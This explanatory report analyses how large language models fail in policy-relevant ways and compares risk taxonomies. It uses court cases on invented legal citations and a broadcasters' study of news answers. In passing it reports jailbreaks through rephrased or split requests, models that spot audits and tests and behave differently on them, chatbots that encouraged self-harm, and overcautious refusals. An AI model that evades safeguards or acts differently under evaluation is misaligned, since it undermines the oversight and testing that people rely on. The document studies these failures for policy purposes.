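# Failure modes of large language models in policy analysis: falsehood, bias and elicited harm

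## How language models produce text and how their failures are studied

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on LLMs. A failure mode is a recurring way an LLM produces output that its developer, its user or the public has reason not to want.

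Policy writing commonly distinguishes three kinds of failure in language models. A confident falsehood, also called a hallucination, is a false or invented statement that the model presents as fact. For example, a model may give the wrong dose of a medicine in the same assured tone as the right one. Bias is a systematic tilt for or against a group of people or a political or moral position. A chatbot is biased, for instance, if it tends to suggest that women ask for a lower salary than men who describe the same job offer. Elicited harm is harmful content or help that a user deliberately gets a model to produce, such as a convincing scam email in a bank's name. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides harmful outputs in much the same way and starts its explanation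 with how the models write.

### Next-token prediction

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* gives the example prompt "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". The likely continuation is "Kate Winslet", so a program that only continues text has answered a question. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. This variation is one reason the same question can get different answers.

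The model learns to assign these probabilities during a stage called pre-training. It receives a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training software compares these with the token that follows in the text. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the usual penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the penalty, and moves on to the next token.

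That formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence that many people have written incurs a smaller penalty than a true one that nobody writes. Models still get a great deal right because the training text contains many true statements, and learning them helps with prediction. But if a prompt asks for the name of a minor actress in a film that few people wrote about, the model still produces one that looks just like a correct answer. Scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know" further encourage guessing. The formula also has no term for fairness or safety, so a model can learn stereotypes and the steps of a recipe for explosives as it learns other regularities in text. Ji and colleagues state that the models have no built-in way to check whether an output is correct or harmful.

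### Training stages and filters

A model fresh from pre-training, called a "base model", reproduces the kinds of text found on the internet, including hate speech and dangerous information. It also does not reliably follow instructions. Developers can address these problems at several stages, starting before pre-training, when they remove duplicates and harmful material from the training text. Ji and colleagues describe drawbacks of this filtering. In one experiment, it made a model less likely to write harmful text, but the filtered versions did consistently worse on standard tests. Keyword filters have also removed a disproportionate share of text by and about minority groups, so an attempt to reduce harmful output can contribute to bias.

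After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. These examples pair requests with good answers, and training on them makes the model much better at responding to a request instead of continuing its text. Fine-tuning on balanced examples, if they are available, can also offset some of the bias the model picked up from its training text.

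Reinforcement learning replaces worked examples with scores. With human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Training then shifts the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to do this kind of work in 2022. Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, uses a model to evaluate and revise answers against a written list of principles, and so needs far fewer human judgements. Both methods reward answers that a person or model approves of, and a badly designed process can reward answers that score well but are not what users want. Where software can check an answer, training can reward correctness directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 government summit, describes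 this method for tasks such as mathematics and computer code. The method offers little help with questions about a politician's record.

Filters work outside the model. An input filter screens the user's prompt and can refuse it before it reaches the model. An output filter, often a separate model that detects harmful text, checks the answer before the user sees it. Filters and refusal training are both safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful output. An input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. Because filters are part of the finished product, testing ChatGPT can give different results from testing the underlying model alone. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model and run it without filters. Ji and colleagues also cite research in which users unintentionally undermined a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it further.

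They called the methods of 2023 "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". Their example is a model that cannot describe the plot of an R-rated film because its developers steered it away from violent content.

### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers use reported incidents to learn whether and how a failure has happened outside the laboratory. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of two well-known public collections. The AI Incident Database, to which contributors submit mainly news articles, held 1,460 incidents. The monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses language models to sort news coverage, held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Such counts rise when AI systems do harm more often per use, but also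 when more people use them or journalists take more interest. The counts alone are not enough to separate these causes, and they do not include the total amount of use, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm.

Their worked example concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. They then estimated the real totals from usage data, chiefly OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On this estimate, the number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to about 12 million in a year. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage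 it, rose by two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60 percent to about a third. I would treat the exact figures with caution, since they apply one company's numbers to every chatbot, and the researchers themselves give only 59 percent weight to the interpretation that use is rising while harm per conversation falls.

Before a case reaches the database, someone must also notice the harm, recognise the AI system's part in it, keep a record and report it, and cases drop out at every step. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers incidents involving children, points out that slow-building harms such as dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report.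 Reporting differs among the three kinds of failure. Others can check an invented fact in a public document, but a job applicant whom a biased model ranks low seldom learns how it ranked anyone else, and people who extract harmful help have good reason to keep quiet about it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can use it to calculate a failure rate and compare models on identical material. It is harder to establish what that rate measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. For example, school word problems, marked by exact match, stand in for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Construct validity is how well the task and metric represent the phenomenon. The study's 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences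 and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Many also measured phenomena that experts define differently, such as "harmlessness".

Only 16 percent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. On a test of 500 questions, the difference between a score of 62 percent and one of 60 percent may be due to chance alone. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for such evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently on them than they would in ordinary use.

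Studying bias requires a different design, because a single answer seldom looks biased. In a paired audit, researchers send the same request twice with one detail changed, usually a name, and compare the answers over many pairs. The method comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that otherwise identical résumés drew more call-backs under White-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. A well-built audit can show that the changed detail caused the difference, but not that the detail means what the researchers think it means. A name also hints at class, and changing the dialect changes the wording of the whole request.

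In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 14.8 million prompts that asked for advice on health, salaries or the law. They signalled race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit label, and measured how far each signal shifted the answers from those given to the same prompt without a signal. The shifts for Black and White users were almost the same when the signal was the same (a correlation of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match), but the correlation fell to about 0.66 between different signals for the same group. Changing the signal therefore affected the answers more than changing the group, and sometimes reversed the direction of the apparent bias.

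Audits can also be so obvious that models identify them as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models sets of applications that were identical except for the names, then asked the purpose of the request. In 89 percent of open-ended answers, the models called it a fairness or bias test. They also ranked the applications as tied every time, even when the only difference was a hobby, so a tie in such a test doesn't show whether a model has a preference. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models called the request a fairness or bias test unprompted only 2 percent of the time.

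In red-teaming, testers play the part of an attacker and adapt to the system as they look for its worst behaviour, because someone who wants harmful help will not keep to prepared questions. One successful attack proves that the behaviour is possible, but Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not imply that the risk is low, particularly where testers had little access or time. Results also vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools that the model can use. The number of successful attacks does not indicate how often real users try them.

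Randomised trials test whether a model's answers would help people do harm, which a successful jailbreak does not show. Researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without a model. The difference in results estimates the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute the difference to the model, which they cannot do with a benchmark or a red-team exercise.

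Such trials are often small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies, all but one of them randomised. The median study had 110 participants, mostly people the researchers could easily reach. If a trial of that size split its participants evenly and 20 percent of those without the model succeeded, it would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise to 45 percent by the usual statistical standards. It would often miss a smaller rise, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a sizeable effect.

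It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI-generated material and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Both tend to make the two groups more alike and so hide uplift. A developer may also update the model during a study, or release a stronger one before the results appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and participants, and to ask for further evidence before extending the result to any other.

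## How three policy documents sort the failures

Researchers have to define falsehood, bias and elicited harm before they can count failures of each kind. A propagandist's false article, for example, could go under falsehood or elicited harm, and the choice changes both totals. Three documents written for policymakers and for organisations that use AI sort failures differently. Ji and colleagues sort them mainly by type of output, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) by type of risk, and Bengio and colleagues by cause and intent.

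### CSET's primer: the type of output

In their December 2023 CSET primer, Ji and colleagues explain how developers try to control what models write. They name three groups of output that motivate this work: inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and outputs from malicious use.

Inaccurate information matters because ordinary users who want true answers act on it. A person who follows false health advice may come to harm, and a voter who reads a false claim about a candidate may turn against that candidate for no good reason. The danger comes from over-reliance, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies. Ji and colleagues expected it to grow as people used the models more.

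They treat biased and toxic text separately because "content does not need to be demonstrably false to cause harm". An insult often makes no factual claim to check. A model that writes short stories in which every nurse is a woman and every surgeon a man has made no error about its invented characters, but it has repeated a stereotype. Ji and colleagues cite research that found political, religious and gender biases in particular models. They also include toxic text, which they consider especially harmful when it reaches children or other vulnerable people.

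Malicious use covers cases where the user wants the harmful output. The primer's worst case is a user who learns to make a bomb or a biological weapon, though Ji and colleagues note that researchers still needed to compare this risk with what people can already find on Google. Their other examples are hacking, scams and disinformation. In all these cases, they expect the main remedy to be having the model refuse.

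"Malicious use" doesn't fit well with the other two labels, because "inaccurate" and "biased" describe a text while "malicious" describes the person who asked for it. An email that asks customers to confirm their account details could come from a bank or a fraudster, and the wording may be identical. The labels can also overlap, since a disinformation article is both inaccurate and malicious. Ji and colleagues don't resolve these overlaps, but they say a full taxonomy was outside their scope and refer readers to a longer one. Their three groups briefly explain why anyone would want to control a model's output, and are too limited for analysts to use as a complete list of the risks.

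Ji and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced controls "cannot guarantee that an LLM will never produce an undesirable output". Whether a control works often depends on how determined the user is, and it may only make unwanted text less frequent. A developer's statement that a model "refuses harmful requests" therefore means little without a failure rate and a description of the requests and of how hard the testers tried. Ji and colleagues complain that in 2023 outsiders had little information on how well the techniques worked in the most popular models.

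In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become harder to elicit harmful outputs, but that users could still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. They also found that existing techniques made errors such as invented information less frequent, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

### NIST's Generative AI Profile: the type of risk

NIST's document is usually known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. It applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, published in January 2023, to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. NIST published the final version in July 2024 as voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use these systems.

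NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. An organisation that follows this definition may give more attention to a rare, grave failure than to a common, trivial one. The Profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation
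- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional attachment
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent
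- value chain and component integration, which concerns data, models and software from outside suppliers

NIST included only risks for which it saw evidence at the time, and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring.

Confabulation is NIST's word for what most people call hallucination. It means "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. NIST also applies the term to output that departs from the user's prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. A model therefore confabulates if it summarises a contract and adds a clause the contract lacks, even if that clause is common in other contracts. It also confabulates if it supports its answer with invented reasoning or citations. Some commenters on the Profile objected that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics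 to a machine, which NIST also regards as a risk. "Confabulation" only partly avoids this problem, since neurologists use the word for the false memories that some patients sincerely report.

NIST's definition of harmful bias and homogenization covers several problems. A system may amplify historical, societal and systemic biases. It may perform worse for some groups or languages than for others, which can lead to discrimination or misplaced confidence. Its outputs may also be too uniform, which can skew decisions and make existing biases worse. One of NIST's examples is a set of image generators that showed too few women, members of racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. Homogenization can also affect many products at once, because those that use the same underlying model can all inherit its errors. The definition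 does not explicitly mention political slant, which US federal procurement principles have addressed since 2025.

NIST also points out that the word "harmful" is hard to apply to gaps between groups, because a harm makes matters worse than some baseline and it is hard to choose the baseline for a gap. Suppose a medical chatbot helps English speakers a great deal and Spanish speakers a little. Both groups are better off than they would be without it, but the gap between them has grown. Some people would call this a harm and others would not. NIST avoids the dispute by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than if no AI system had existed. These examples are convincing, but they give no guidance on cases like the chatbot, which many real disputes about bias resemble.

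NIST's category of dangerous, violent or hateful content includes "eased production of and access to violent, inciting, radicalizing, or threatening content", recommendations to commit self-harm or illegal acts, and difficulty in controlling the public's exposure to hateful, disparaging or stereotyping content. "Eased" is important because instructions for violence existed before language models, and the risk lies in how much easier a model makes them to get. NIST discusses jailbreaks here, but the category also covers a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a person in distress who never tried to jailbreak it. It also includes hateful text, which Ji and colleagues group with bias.

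NIST labelled each of the twelve risks by its outcome, its object or its source. Privacy is something people can lose, confabulation is something a model does, and the value chain is where problems begin. One event can therefore carry several labels. If a model wrongly infers that a named person has an illness, the inference is a confabulation, and NIST notes that it can also harm the person's privacy even though it is false.

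In a footnote, NIST offers a shorter grouping, taken partly from the 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. It lists confabulation, harmful bias, and dangerous or violent recommendations under malfunctions; weapons information, information security and disinformation under misuse; and environmental impacts and intellectual property under risks to society. Data privacy appears in all three groups, and NIST acknowledges that some risks belong to more than one group. The grouping is rough, since dangerous recommendations are listed under malfunctions even though a person who jailbreaks a model to get them has misused it.

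NIST wrote the Profile under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In June 2026 the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed only the July 2024 edition of the Profile. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the general framework, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to that framework for public comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, in which SI stands for "super intelligence".

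The Action Plan's instruction applies to the general framework, not the Profile. But three of the Profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover closely related subjects. If NIST later revises the Profile to match, those categories could shrink or disappear even if models fail as often as before.

### The International AI Safety Report: cause and intent

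In the 2026 edition of their report, published that February, Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means using a system to do harm, and covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are cases where the system itself goes wrong. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society and can arise even when every system works as its makers intended. Here Bengio and colleagues discuss effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

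Hallucination comes under malfunctions, in a part on reliability that also covers flawed computer code and misleading advice. The other part covers loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Both come under malfunctions because neither requires a user with bad intentions, and this sorting by cause doesn't indicate how serious a failure is.

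Distinguishing malicious use from model error helps in choosing countermeasures. A fraudster will look for a way around a new safeguard, but a model's tendency to invent citations does not adapt to the developer's fixes. Measures against malicious use therefore need testing by people who try to defeat them, while developers can use a well-chosen sample of ordinary questions to check whether hallucinations have become rarer.

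Intent is often hard to establish, though. A company may ask for a fake scam email to train its staff, and a criminal may ask for the same email in the same words. Neither an analyst nor the model can distinguish the two requests from the chat log alone. NIST's labels partly avoid this problem because they mostly describe the content or the damage.

The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues explain that, after consultation, they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They intend it to complement work on broader concerns such as fairness, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. They do not argue that developers have solved the problem of bias or that it matters less than before. A policymaker who uses only the 2026 edition as a list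 of things to regulate could easily get that impression, because it has no heading for discrimination.

Bengio and colleagues' report still contains some of the evidence on bias, but under other names. They observe, for instance, that models perform worse in languages that are less common in the training data, and they present this as a limit on capability. NIST treats the same gap as a form of harmful bias, because speakers of those languages may get worse results and may not know it.

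### DeepMind's six risk areas and the EU's four

These schemes resemble each other partly because of an older list. In 2021 Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, which describes 21 risks in six areas. Ji and colleagues cite it, as does NIST. For a longer taxonomy, the CSET primer refers readers to *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models*, a 2022 paper by many of the same researchers.

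Three of DeepMind's six areas closely match CSET's groups: misinformation harms; discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; and malicious uses. The other three are information hazards, such as leaks of private data; human-computer interaction harms, such as misplaced trust in a system that seems human; and automation, access and environmental harms, such as lost jobs and energy use. NIST kept most of the six areas but has no separate entry for jobs. Bengio and colleagues include jobs and misplaced trust, and since 2026 have left out discrimination, privacy and the environment.

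The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is much more selective. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assess four specified "systemic risks" in their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks of similar gravity. The criterion is the scale of the possible damage, so the four risks do not include invented court citations or biased rankings of job applicants, though these may be far more common than attempts to make weapons.

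The term "systemic risk" can mislead because its meaning varies. Bengio and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Their own report uses it for the effects of widespread use. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent therefore poses a systemic risk in EU terms but a malicious-use risk in theirs. Their report also counts job losses as a systemic risk, although these are not among the EU's four systemic risks.

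### A false medical summary under each scheme

To compare the schemes, suppose a clinic uses a language model to summarise patients' records. One summary states that a patient has no drug allergies, although the record lists a penicillin allergy, and the doctor prescribes penicillin. NIST gives a similar example under confabulation, in which a false summary leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. On these facts, the error clearly fits a category in every scheme. The table shows how the classification changes if the clinic then learns more.

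| What the clinic finds | Ji and colleagues | NIST | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary contradicts the record | Inaccurate information | Confabulation | Malfunction (reliability) |
| Such errors are more common when the records are in Spanish | Inaccurate information and bias | Confabulation and harmful bias | Malfunction; bias as such is outside the 2026 edition |
| An employee had the model write a false summary for an insurance fraud | Malicious use | Information integrity | Malicious use (criminal activity) |
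| The doctor had stopped checking summaries against records | Inaccurate information, made worse by over-reliance | Confabulation and human-AI configuration | Malfunction, and a systemic risk to human autonomy |

The false sentence and the danger to the patient are the same in every row, but the clinic needs different evidence for each finding. It can find the contradiction by checking one record. It has to check many summaries in both languages to learn that errors are more common for Spanish records. It can establish fraud only by finding out who requested the summary and why, which the text probably won't show.

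The remedies also differ. A better model would help with the original error, as would a rule that every statement in a summary must link to a line in the record. Neither would do much about an employee who wants a false summary and can write one by hand. If the doctor no longer reads the records, a more accurate model may make that habit worse, because the remaining errors will be rarer and less expected.

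### Overlaps, omissions and the case for three categories

The table supports the common objection that dividing failures into falsehoods, bias and elicited harm hides overlaps. Another objection is that the division omits several failures, including breaches of privacy, over-reliance and the actions of AI agents.

Privacy is the clearest omission. NIST reports that language models have revealed sensitive information from their training data under deliberate attack. They may also infer private facts about a person by combining scattered sources. If a model reveals someone's real medical history in reply to an innocent question, the failure fits none of the three categories, because the answer is true, it need not favour any group, and the user did not try to extract it.

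Over-reliance differs from all of these failures because the user partly causes it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A benchmark that scores only the model's answers would not measure this effect.

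Agents are also hard to fit into this scheme. An AI agent carries out tasks on a computer with limited supervision, so it can delete a file or send money to the wrong account. These are actions, and "falsehood" describes them poorly, even if the agent made the payment because it had the wrong account number. Ji and colleagues were writing about text, at a time when chatbots were the main way people used language models. Bengio and colleagues place agents' errors under reliability and consider them more dangerous than a chatbot's, because people have less opportunity to intervene before the damage is done.

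Some harmful answers are also hard to place because the person at risk is the user. Bengio and colleagues discuss a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with questions related to suicide. All three reliably refused the most dangerous requests for instructions and answered factual questions that carried very little risk. They differed on questions in between, such as the easiest way to buy a firearm in the United States. A correct answer to that question is neither false nor biased, and a suicidal person who asks it is hardly a malicious user in CSET's sense. NIST's category of dangerous content comes closest. Bengio and colleagues put the test under systemic risks, in their discussion of human autonomy and mental health.

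The usual defence of the three categories is that each calls for a different remedy. Refusal is a sensible response to a request for a bomb recipe, but a poor remedy for false health advice, because a model that refuses every health question also withholds its correct answers. A model can reduce falsehoods by relying on documents that the user can check, or by abstaining when it lacks the information. Neither measure removes a stereotype from a short story. For that, Ji and colleagues suggest further training on more balanced examples. An analyst who writes only that a model's output was "harmful" does not tell the developer which of these remedies to try.

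This defence is a persuasive reason to keep the three kinds of output apart, but it also strengthens the complaint about omissions. If distinct remedies justify separate categories, over-reliance should have its own. The measures that Bengio and colleagues discuss are to give users accurate expectations of a system and to make them think more slowly before they accept its suggestions, neither of which changes the model. Protecting privacy requires care over which personal data enter the training text. For agents, the obvious precaution is to limit what they can do without a person's approval.

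The remedies also partly overlap. Ji and colleagues organise their primer by stages of development, because developers use the same tools, such as human feedback, against all three kinds of output. NIST links each risk to the qualities of a trustworthy system that it threatens, and it links both confabulation and harmful bias to fairness, validity and reliability.

One way to deal with the overlaps is to record several facts about each case instead of forcing it under one heading. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) does this for 499 publicly reported incidents. It classifies the failure behind each incident, the harm that followed and the people who suffered it. Most of the incidents arose from the way people used the systems, and they mostly harmed people other than the users. As in any incident collection, these proportions depend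 on what people chose to report, but they show that a scheme that looks only at the system's answer can miss who is harmed.

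## False answers in use: court filings and news questions

False statements are easiest to count where someone routinely checks a text and publishes the result, as happens in courts. Opposing lawyers have every reason to look up the decisions a legal brief cites, and judges rule in public documents. Invented citations in court filings are therefore among the best-documented harms from language models. Broadcasters have gathered a different sort of evidence by grading chatbots' answers to questions about the news.

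### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier decisions that supported a longer deadline. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT. ChatGPT supplied several, with quotations, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, and they filed it in March 2023 without looking up the cases.

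Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that at least six of the cited cases did not exist and that the supposed copies contained further false citations. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it had answered that it was. ChatGPT produced both the citation and this answer by predicting text, so the answer did not verify that the case existed.

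On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. On the same day he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late, so Mata would probably have lost even without the invented cases.

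Mata is the landmark case, but Charlotin lists earlier ones. In April 2023 Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing partly written with ChatGPT. In May an Australian appeal court found that a man representing himself had cited authorities that did not exist, and it suspected that a chatbot had generated them.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, though he includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation.

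The programmer Simon Willison (2025) counted 116 cases from 12 countries in Charlotin's database in May 2025. NPR (2025), the US public radio network, gave a total of 206 that July. The database had 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Between those last two dates it grew by about five entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know to look for invented cases, so part of the rise may come from better detection.

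The United States accounts for 1,492 of the October entries, about two-thirds, and the rest come from dozens of other countries. Vaquill downloaded the data and sorted the US entries by who filed the material and what happened afterward.

| US entries on 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Filed by people representing themselves | 885 |
| Involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Involving a lawyer, with a professional sanction | 116 |
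| Involving a lawyer, with a payment above $1 | 158 |
| Involving a lawyer, with a payment of $5,000 or more | 69 |

People who represent themselves make up the larger group, perhaps partly because they often lack access to the databases that lawyers use to check citations. The count does not show that they make this mistake more often than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many people in either group use a chatbot to prepare their filings. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

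Most of these lawyers received no professional sanction. Where a case led to a payment, the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. The court found that the lawyers had deleted fake cases from a brief but kept the legal claims that rested on them. The payments include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties, so they are a poor measure of how seriously courts take the fabrication itself.

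Several courts have based the penalty partly on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the errors. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In Fletcher v. Experian (2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that the amount would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. These penalties punish dishonesty as well as carelessness, and the heaviest ones mostly reflect how lawyers responded when caught.

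Invented citations also harm people who never used a chatbot. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who warned that they waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and may hurt the reputation of judges whose names appear on fake opinions. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file them still win "because they were right on the merits". In one case a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

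The problem extends beyond ChatGPT. For 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 entries name ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name products made for lawyers. These products usually search a collection of real legal documents before the model answers, which should reduce invention. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 test in which leading legal research tools still hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions. These percentages do not apply directly to briefs, because the test used researchers' questions and a careful lawyer would catch many of the errors before filing.

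The database can't provide an error rate for AI-assisted briefs either. If Americans had filed 150,000 AI-assisted documents over the period, the 1,492 bad ones would be about 1 percent. If they had filed 15 million, the rate would be about 0.01 percent. Even with the right total, the calculation would miss every fake citation that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

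In the court cases, a person put the false statement into a document and signed it. The issue in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) was who is responsible when a company's chatbot gives a customer false information.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied for the refund and was refused. He had kept a screenshot of the chat.

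Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and that he could have found the correct rule through the link. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

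This case is doubtful evidence about large language models, although Bengio and colleagues list it as an example of hallucination. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. An older system with prewritten answers could have made the same mistake if someone had entered the wrong rule. The decision matters mainly for its reasoning on responsibility, which does not depend on the technology. It binds no other court, but companies that try to disown their chatbots' answers now face a published ruling against that position.

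### How journalists graded answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to measure how often AI assistants get the news wrong. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. According to Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*, they used the same 30 core questions so that they could compare results across countries. They collected more than 3,000 answers, mostly in late May and early June 2025.

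Professional journalists then graded each answer on whether its facts were right, whether its sources supported them, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context. On each criterion, they could record no problem, some problem or a significant problem. An answer counted towards the headline figure if it had a significant problem on at least one criterion.

On that rule, 45 percent of the answers had a significant problem. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that the share was 81 percent when smaller problems were counted too. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common, appearing in 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had major errors of accuracy. In one such error, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death in April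 2025.

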